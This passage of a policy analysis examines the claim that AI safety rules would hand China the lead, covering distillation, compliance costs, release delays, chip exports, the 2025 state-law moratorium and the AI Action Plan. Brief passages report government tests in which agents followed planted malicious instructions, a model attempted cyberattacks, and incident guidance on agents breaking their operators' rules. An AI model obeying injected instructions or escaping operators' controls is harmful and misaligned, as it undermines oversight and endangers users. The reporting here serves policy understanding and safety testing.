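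Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly through good engineering and partly, American companies allege, through distillation, which means training on the output of American models. According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms, many of them through fraudulent accounts. The count is Anthropic's own, and SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot distinguish copying from independent progress. But a laboratory that learns from American models depends to some extent on their release, so a rule that delayed those releases would also slow the laboratory.

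### What safety rules cost developers

How much would a rule have to slow American laboratories to lose the race? Suppose it slows them by a fraction s while Chinese laboratories continue at full speed. After T months, the Americans have lost s × T months of progress. To use up a seven-month lead in three years, s would have to be

7 / 36 ≈ 0.19,

or a slowdown of 19%. For a four-month lead, the figure is 11%. Rules could do that if they forced laboratories to stop training or took away a large part of their computing power. It is hard to see how a duty to publish a safety plan would.

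A test before release causes a different kind of delay. If every model has to wait 30 days, American products reach the public a month later, but the delays do not add up, because the company can train its next model while it waits. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to see powerful models early. A leaked draft had allowed up to 90 days, and the final order allowed 30. CSIS thought the cut probably reflected, in part, the industry's concern that regulation would threaten America's edge over China. Ninety days would be a large part of a seven-month lead if companies could do nothing else while they waited.

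#### A worked example

The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, shows how a disclosure duty compares with the cost of training. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second at most. If it manages 40% of that in practice, a run at the threshold takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

which is about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $139 million.

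At a generous $200 an hour for engineers and lawyers, the department's estimate of 5,000 hours of paperwork a year comes to $1 million. If one company did all of it, it would pay 0.7% of the cost of one training run. If the department's estimate was ten times too low and 15 companies shared the work equally, each would pay about $670,000, or 0.5% of the cost of a run. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft alone was spending more than $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure.

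The calculation leaves out the cost of the tests whose results companies would have to report, and carefully testing a frontier model can cost far more than writing up the results. But the largest developers already run such tests, and several had agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. These developers would bear much of the testing cost even without a reporting requirement.

#### Rules that cost more

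Few measurements of compliance costs exist, partly because the first binding duties on frontier developers are so recent, but there are forecasts for the EU's high-risk rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, put the cost at up to about €29,000 a year for each system. A company that had to build a quality-management system from nothing would pay another €193,000 to €330,000. Those sums would be a burden for a start-up with one product, the kind of company Cruz had in mind when he spoke of heavy compliance costs.

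Differences between laws add to the expense. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that governments increasingly agree on the broad content of frontier rules but still disagree on definitions and scope. A company may therefore have to describe the same precautions in several ways. Lehane's complaint about a patchwork is reasonable in this respect, but a common federal standard would solve that problem as well as having no rules would. At the Senate hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that setting standards would help the United States move faster.

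The more expensive rules mostly fall on businesses that use AI, such as banks that must document their credit software, and these businesses are not competing with DeepSeek to build better models. Someone who agrees with Smith that adoption decides the race can still object to those costs. But Cruz's comparison with Europe does not show how large they are. He attributed much of America's extra growth to shale oil and gas, and the first few bans in the EU's AI Act had applied for only three months when he spoke.

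#### Delayed releases in Europe

The best evidence on whether regulation keeps models off the market comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. GovAI listed 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

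GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributed the EU's higher rate to tougher enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to AI.

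The models that matter most for a race rarely reached Britain or the EU late. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch's index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could build on the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

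GovAI could not test the AI Act properly. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until after the period ended. The study also relied on public explanations, and a company has some reason to blame a regulator when its product is not ready. More importantly for the competition argument, the study measures when Europeans could use a model, and a company can keep developing a product in California while withholding it from Europe.

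Critics of regulation have nevertheless used the numbers. In October 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, by the journalist Elle Smith (2026), cited the 7% and 11% as evidence that "regulatory friction" was already delaying access. The article opposed a proposed British power to test models. Smith was right that Britain depends on foreign models, but delays caused mainly by privacy law are weak evidence of what a safety test would do. GovAI suggested that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access, since US export controls had led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models.

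### China's own rules

China has its own AI rules, which is consistent with Sacks's claim that other countries will not play by American ones. In one respect China has been stricter than the United States. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 generative services by the end of 2024.

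A technical standard from February 2024 details the assessment. It lists 31 risks and calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible or audible to users, and others go in the file's metadata.

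China added to these duties in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January. A new article promises state support for AI research and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendments also raised fines for serious breaches of network security. A few days earlier, the internet regulator had published draft rules for AI companions, with comments due in January. Under the draft, companion services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over if a user talked of suicide.

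The Chinese government designed much of this to control political speech. The first risks in the technical standard concern subversion and threats to national unity, and someone worried about bioweapons or runaway AI would find the list poorly targeted. The 2023 measures also exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China, so Moonshot could publish a model abroad whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests.

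Supporters of the competition argument are therefore right that China had not imposed limits equal to those Western safety advocates want. By the end of 2026 the two governments had only talked about joint guardrails. That does not show whether China would accept equal limits. In the CFR podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, flatly rejected the assumption that China would keep going if America slowed down. Nobody can test his view while neither side offers to slow down.

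China's rules are relevant to how much regulation holds back AI companies. Chinese laboratories kept pace with American ones, or gained on them, while their government made them register services and pass a security assessment before launch. These requirements were a burden, and Chinese companies might have moved faster without them, but the companies still became the rivals that Sacks and Cruz worry about.

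### Selling chips to the rival

Even if every premise were true, cutting safety rules would be only one way to protect a lead. Limiting China's supply of advanced chips is more direct, but the administration spent much of 2025 loosening chip restrictions.

In his last week in office, Biden issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and a few others stayed shut out. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The older limits on direct sales to China remained. Cruz had told the hearing five days earlier that the rule would have handed key markets to China. OpenAI also believed that America was in a race with China, but it had asked the White House to keep the three groups,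 drop the caps on computing power and move more countries into the top group.

The government then loosened its limits on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it had required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department formalised this in a rule that let it approve sales case by case.

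In the same week in December, Sacks defended a plan to override state AI laws, partly by arguing that those laws would let China "race ahead". In *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, Lee (2025) wrote that China is a "useful bogeyman" until technology companies want to sell there.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, defended chip sales to China by arguing that every American chip sold there takes revenue from Chinese makers such as Huawei and so slows their progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). On this view, the winner of the race is the country whose technology the world uses. Beijing gave the argument some support when it told its own technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* noted that Sacks also used the race to justify chip exports to the United Arab Emirates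 and Saudi Arabia. When advocates of a harder line objected, he replied that he considered himself a "China hawk", according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

Krishnan's reasoning is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the case against safety rules. If market share decides the race, and America can therefore accept helping Chinese laboratories train better models for the sake of Nvidia's sales, it should also be able to accept a month's delay for a safety test. If staying months ahead in capability decides it, selling H200s to those laboratories is a larger concession than almost any disclosure duty. Axios pointed to another inconsistency, which was that the government's share of the revenue left American companies with less money to compete.

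By late 2026 Washington had moved back towards restriction. In November the Commerce Department introduced a new rule on Chinese companies' access to chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the rule restricts these companies' use of data centres outside China. It also said that the rule, along with OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation, was delaying new Chinese models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

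Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in making the restrictions sound harsh. But if its forecast is even half right, chip policy can change the American lead by several months, and no supporter of the competition argument has produced a comparable figure for a safety rule.

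## The proposed ban on state AI laws, May to July 2025

At his Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Cruz cited the old ten-year moratorium on internet taxes as a model for AI. Three days later, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending measures. The House passed the bill with the moratorium included, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

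### The House text

The moratorium was a subsection of section 43201 in the text that the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) released on Sunday 11 May. The section first gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, as the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows. It then barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still pass AI laws but could not enforce new or existing ones.

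The definition of an automated decision system was broad, covering any computational process, including ordinary statistics and data analytics, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. A simple formula that scores would-be tenants on their rent history would have qualified.

The drafters exempted laws mainly intended to help companies deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits. They also exempted general laws. As the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explained, a state could still enforce a ban on deceptive business practices against an AI company if the ban treated comparable products without AI the same way. R Street, a free-market think tank, supported the moratorium.

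The committee approved the text on 14 May, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Before the floor vote, House Republicans made two changes. They limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper) and exempted state laws with criminal penalties (reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). The first change made little difference, because almost every commercial AI product crosses state lines. The second would have protected a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes of children, for example.

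The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 early on 22 May. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) lists the vote under the previous day because the sitting ran overnight. All 215 votes in favour came from Republicans. Two Republicans voted against and one voted "present".

The House never held a separate floor vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and wrote in early June that she had not known the moratorium was in it. She said she would have voted no if she had known, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

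### Which laws it would have stopped

The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Haykel's *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined laws in five areas, including children's online safety and government use of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that half the states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns.

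Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI was the clearest example of a law the ban would have blocked. Its duties apply specifically to AI, so the exception for general laws would not have covered it. If the House text had become law in July 2025, Colorado could not have enforced its statute before July 2035.

Utah would have lost a smaller protection, its requirement that businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI. That rule costs businesses little to follow, but it too applies only to AI.

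Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is harder to classify. It lets musicians and others sue over unauthorised use of their voices, and it covers human impersonators as well as software, so a court might have treated it as a general law. But it also lets them sue anyone who distributes a tool made mainly for copying people's voices or likenesses without permission. That part looks much more like AI regulation, and Tennessee would probably have had to defend it in court.

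No state had yet enacted a law imposing safety duties on the developers of frontier models. California and New York both did so by the end of 2025, and the House text would have barred them from enforcing those laws.

### Budget reconciliation and the Senate version

Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. *Budget reconciliation* lets the Senate pass a tax and spending bill by simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps the majority from using it for other legislation by barring "extraneous" provisions. Broadly, these are provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other aim. The Senate's parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on what breaks the rule, and waiving it takes 60 votes.

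The Senate applied the rule to other parts of the same bill. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, proposed an amendment that would have cut Medicaid payments to some states. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) records that 56 senators voted to waive the rule for it, but the amendment failed despite this majority.

A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. The House had put the ban alongside $500 million for computer systems, but the two did not depend on each other. Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) warned in May that the ban might break Senate rules.

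Cruz's committee therefore rewrote it and on 5 June released a version that dropped the direct ban, as Fulton reported for CQ Roll Call. The new version added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend internet service. A state could receive a share of the new money only if it stopped enforcing its AI laws for ten years. On 21 June the parliamentarian found that the revised moratorium complied with the Byrd rule, CFO Dive reported.

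This made the moratorium much weaker on paper. In the final Senate draft, $25 million of the new money went to negotiating bulk purchasing deals. The remaining $475 million, shared equally among the 56 states and territories in the programme, would come to

$475 million / 56 ≈ $8.5 million each.

California could have given up a sum of that size and kept all its AI laws. The average share of the original $42.45 billion was about $758 million, so the pressure on states depended on whether they could lose that money too.

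Cruz said states' existing BEAD money was not at risk. Cantwell, his Democratic counterpart on the committee, said it was. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that they still disagreed on 30 June. The final draft largely supports Cantwell. If a state accepted any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, the official running BEAD could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the draft did not limit this to the new grants. A state that refused the new money faced no such risk, but a governor who accepted $8.5 million could have put hundreds of millions at risk, even if the AI law was passed by a later legislature.

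Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, Cruz's own state, had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have put the state's share at risk, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

### The two coalitions

Supporters of the ban mostly complained that companies would face fifty different sets of rules. The National Association of Manufacturers warned that such a patchwork could stifle innovation, and the National Retail Federation wanted Congress to suspend both existing and future state laws, according to endorsements listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. They had some reason to worry, because legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, according to a Transparency Coalition count reported by The Markup (2025). Most state bills, however, never become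 law.

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, gave a constitutional version of the complaint, saying that the federal government should set the rules for interstate commerce (Jackson, 2025, *'Big Beautiful' Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*). Congress has that power, but the moratorium would have suspended the states' rules without creating any federal ones. Companies would have had uniformity only because they had nothing to comply with beyond general law.

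Cruz and House Speaker Mike Johnson added the competition argument. Johnson told reporters in early June that heavy regulation by 50 states would have "national security implications", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The large AI companies were divided. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take away the states' power to regulate AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt when AI was changing so fast, and called for a federal transparency standard.

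On 27 June, more than 100 organisations signed a joint letter opposing the moratorium. Most were concerned with child safety, and they ranged from the NAACP to conservative Christian groups. Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, said the moratorium would give AI companies a licence to sell dangerous products "with impunity", according to PBS News.

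State officials of both parties opposed it too. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* cited opposition from 260 state lawmakers and a letter from 40 attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee later put the number of attorneys general at 37. NASCIO (2025), which represents the states' chief information officers, joined other state and local government bodies in a separate letter on 26 June.

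Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders the next day, asking them to strip out the moratorium because it would suspend state laws while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Washington. The governors praised the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of AI dominance, and they agreed that AI was the next front in industrial competition with "Communist China". They also pointed out that states had themselves acted against China by banning companies linked to it from owning farmland and property near military bases.

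This letter was awkward for Cruz because it accepted his view of China. It gave examples of state laws that protected people, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, and neither Cruz nor Johnson had shown that such laws slowed American developers.

### The five-year compromise and the vote

Democrats and their independent allies had 47 votes in the Senate. Amendments fail on a tie, as three Democratic amendments to the bill did during the same session, so Democrats needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium. Fox News later named Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as Republicans who had worked together to block it. Cruz probably needed Blackburn's vote, and he negotiated with her over the last weekend of June.

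They submitted their compromise on 29 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). The full text in the Congressional Record (2025) cut the moratorium to five years and named kinds of general law that states could keep enforcing, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn, who represents Nashville's musicians, cared most about these subjects.

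The concession let states apply those laws to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. A company accused of harming children could therefore argue that the state's law burdened its AI too heavily. Social networks could make this argument too, because their recommendation algorithms would count as automated decision systems. Cantwell called this a "get out of jail free card" for Meta and TikTok in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. The compromise also lacked the House's exception for criminal penalties. In a statement that the committee published, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the ten-year version in one respect.

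| Version | Length | Who had to comply | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, 11 May | 10 years | Every state | Laws that help deployment, general laws |
| House floor, 22 May | 10 years | Every state | The same, plus criminal penalties |
| Senate committee, 5 June | 10 years | States taking new BEAD money | Laws that help deployment, general laws |
| Blackburn and Cruz, 29 June | 5 years | States taking new BEAD money | The same, with child safety and likeness laws named but subject to a burden test |

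Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the consultancy FGS Global (2025). She and Cantwell then proposed an amendment to strike the section.

Cruz told the Senate that the compromise had been certain to pass a few hours earlier and that Trump had called it "terrific". He withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have spared his colleagues from going on record. Blackburn asked for a roll call. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium. Senators voted early on 1 July, but the Congressional Record lists the vote under 30 June because the sitting had begun that morning.

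The Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed to the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

### Why the China argument failed in the Senate

The House vote is weak evidence that the China argument had persuaded anyone. Representatives were voting on Trump's main domestic bill, with the moratorium "buried nearly 300 pages" into it, as Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, complained on 3 June. A Republican who disliked the moratorium but wanted the tax cuts had good reason to vote yes in May, while a Republican senator with the same views could later remove the moratorium and keep the tax cuts. Johnson also made his remark about national security after the House had voted.

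The Senate's 99 votes against the provision also overstate the opposition to it. Once the deal had collapsed, Cruz and others who had supported the provision voted to strike it. An earlier vote might have been close.

Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke immediately before the roll call. Cruz said that China "hated the deal", and listed it with Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that he said wanted to impose "woke AI". He offered no evidence that Beijing had taken a position. Blackburn did not respond to his point about China. She said that Congress had repeatedly failed to legislate on new technology, naming online privacy and two bills on AI copies of people's work and likenesses, and that the states had acted in the meantime. After the vote, Cantwell used the competition argument to support the result. She said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium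 from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that it would let Congress write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

Axios (2025) attributed Republican resistance to the ban to senators' belief that their states had valuable AI laws, and to their fear of losing broadband grants. An analysis carried by MarketBeat described a split between Republicans who distrusted the power of large technology companies and those who wanted a single federal approach to compete with China. It also gave credit to conservative activists such as Mike Davis. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same pattern as in the long dispute over digital privacy, in which states filled a gap left by Congress and disagreement over preemption then stopped the federal bills.

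Axios's explanation fits the states involved especially well. The 17 governors who signed the letter came from states with 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, so most Republican senators would have had to overrule a governor of their own party. Those governors could name the laws and the broadband money at stake, while Cruz had only a general claim about China. He never explained on the floor how Tennessee's protection for singers' voices or Utah's AI disclosure rule would help a Chinese laboratory catch up.

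Blackburn's complaint that Congress had failed to act was compatible with preemption tied to real federal rules. According to a later report by the Center for American Progress, Republican leaders in the House instead considered preemption again that November, through the annual defence bill.

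## The US AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), also titled "Winning the Race", which Trump had ordered in January. Sacks, science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, then serving as national security adviser, signed the plan. They compared AI to the space race and argued that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

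The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, so it did not repeal any rule or bind any company by itself. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counted 103 recommendations. They fall under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most neither add nor remove safety constraints.

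| Pillar | Removes rules | Keeps or adds safety work | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Limits on funding for states with burdensome AI laws, reviews by two federal commissions, cuts to NIST's risk framework | Research on interpretability and control, better testing methods | Worker training, scientific data, support for open-weight models |
| Infrastructure | Faster environmental permits for data centres | Incident response, secure data centres | Power grid, chip factories |
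| Diplomacy and security | Opposition to "burdensome" international rules | National security testing, DNA screening | Exports of American AI, chip controls |

The environmental rules limit pollution from building and running data centres, and have nothing to do with how safe a model is.

### How the plan uses China

The plan names China in only three places. It calls for tests of whether Chinese models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points". It contrasts America's stagnant energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid. And it proposes to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, where it says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Elsewhere it refers to "competitors", "rivals" or "adversaries".

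None of the three passages gives China as a reason to cut safety rules. The section on "red tape" says only that companies must be free of it for America "to maintain global leadership". Most readers knew that this meant staying ahead of China, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the policy's aim as supremacy in the race with China. But the Action Plan does not identify a rule that was helping China or estimate how much any rule slowed American developers.

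The AI Action Plan also used America's lead as a reason for more testing. It argued that because American models are ahead, their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this reasoning, the government should test American models carefully because the country is in a race.

### Cutting federal and state rules

Only five of the 103 recommendations appear under the heading on red tape. Under the two general ones, the White House science office was to ask businesses which federal regulations held AI back, and OMB was to work with agencies to revise or repeal those regulations. The science office issued its request in September 2025, according to the Wilson Center.

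Under the plan, agencies with discretionary AI-related funding were also to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. Like the Senate's version of the moratorium, this used federal money as leverage, but it did not need a vote in Congress. It was also narrower, because it concerned only rules that might affect the funded work. For example, a state that restricted medical AI might get less from a federal grant for AI in hospitals, but its law on political deepfakes would be unlikely to affect that grant. The plan added that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "prudent" or "burdensome", which left much of the interpretation to the agencies.

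The White House also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state laws that conflict with powers Congress has given it, so the FCC might have preempted some state AI laws without a new statute. But Congress wrote the Act to regulate communications, and a state law on AI in hiring has little to do with running a network. Trump returned to both the funding threat and the FCC in his December 2025 order.

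The last of the five had the clearest result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, was to review the investigations it had opened under Biden, along with all its final orders and settlements, and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate product reviews. The commission argued that customers could use it to produce false reviews in bulk, and the settlement banned Rytr from offering the service. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the settlement aside, citing the plan, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* described this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

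The FTC said it set aside the settlement because it burdened innovation without benefiting consumers, and because the original complaint had not shown a breach of the law. The second reason would have been enough without the plan. The decision came from Andrew Ferguson, the chair, and Mark Meador, both Republicans and the only sitting members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Ferguson had voted against the case in 2024, so the plan gave him an occasion to undo something he already thought was wrong. Fake product reviews also have no obvious bearing on competition with China.

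Under a separate heading on free speech, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. The framework is voluntary, so this could change the advice companies receive but not their obligations. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work. NIST was still updating it at the end of August, and the 2023 version remained in use.

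### Testing American and Chinese models

The plan gave CAISI, which the Commerce Department had renamed the month before, a central role in the government's safety work. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, nuclear or other weapons. It would do this "in partnership with" the models' developers, so a company could still refuse.

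By March 2026 CAISI's agreements with frontier laboratories also waived the companies' terms of service so that testers could try to break the models' safeguards, according to NIST. CAISI chaired a task force on national security testing whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Some of this work was older than the plan, which gave it the president's backing. The Commerce Department set up the task force in November 2024, under Biden, and CAISI's predecessor published its first experiments on hijacking AI agents in January 2025.

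NIST added to the testing programme during 2026. In July, Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported that the platform would grade models on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train on the answers. In November, NIST asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

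The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with it, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's *Super intelligence* page.

The plan also asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship, hidden backdoors and other security flaws, and this testing is one of the plan's best-documented results. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in 2026. The Wilson Center could not tell from public records whether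 agencies used the findings when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. The evaluations may steer American customers away from insecure products, but they impose no obligations on American developers.

### Interpretability, control and incidents

The plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to trust in defence, where lives are at stake. It therefore recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme of research into why a model produces a given output (interpretability), how to keep a system within set limits even if it behaves badly (control), and how to make models withstand inputs designed to mislead them (adversarial robustness). The Wilson Center's account of the plan's first year does not mention the programme, so its progress is unclear.

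The record on incident response is better. The plan asked NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to prepare emergency teams for AI system failures, mainly to protect critical services. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed updating the agency's main guide to cybersecurity incidents as future work.

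In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA went further than the plan with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers agents that break their operators' rules or security measures without being told to. It advises developers to monitor agents during training and testing, preserve evidence, shut down unwanted activity, and check that an agent is contained before restarting it. CAISI helped write the guidance, although Lutnick had left loss of control off his list of its priorities in June 2025. The guidance also advises companies to notify the government of incidents. All ten practices are voluntary, whereas Biden's order had required developers to report their safety test results.

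### DNA screening

The plan would have required every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The screening requirement was the firmest safety duty in the plan, although it would have applied to research institutions, not AI developers.

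By 27 August 2026, the government had not delivered a new screening framework with enforcement or a system for sharing information. The Wilson Center found neither, though it acknowledged that some work might not be public. The 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to attest that they screened, still applied more than a year after Trump's deadline for revising or replacing it.

### The companion orders

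Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, listed on the government's site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The first aimed to speed up federal permits for data centres. By August 2026, two projects, in Richmond and Ohio, had entered the faster process, though the Wilson Center had found no evidence yet that it shortened permitting times. The second order set up a programme to export packages of American chips, models and software. The programme had drawn 78 applications by August 2026, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named a winner.

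The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Contracts had to require vendors to pay the cost of shutting down their systems if the government cancelled over a breach. OMB issued detailed guidance in December 2025. The order put a new condition on American developers who sell to the government, while the administration was arguing that regulation would make America lose its lead.

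### Reactions and the first year

Anthropic welcomed the plan on the day it came out and praised its support for CAISI's testing and for research on interpretability and control. The company also wanted binding transparency rules for frontier developers, and it criticised the decision that month to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about extinction from AI, called his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". He disliked the talk of a race but thought most of the concrete proposals were sensible.

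Other readers saw the plan mainly as a favour to industry. *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*, an article in the trade publication GRIP, said the plan gave AI companies "a green light" to move as fast as they wanted. Dozens of labour, consumer and environmental groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan", arguing that lobbyists for technology and oil companies should not write the rules.

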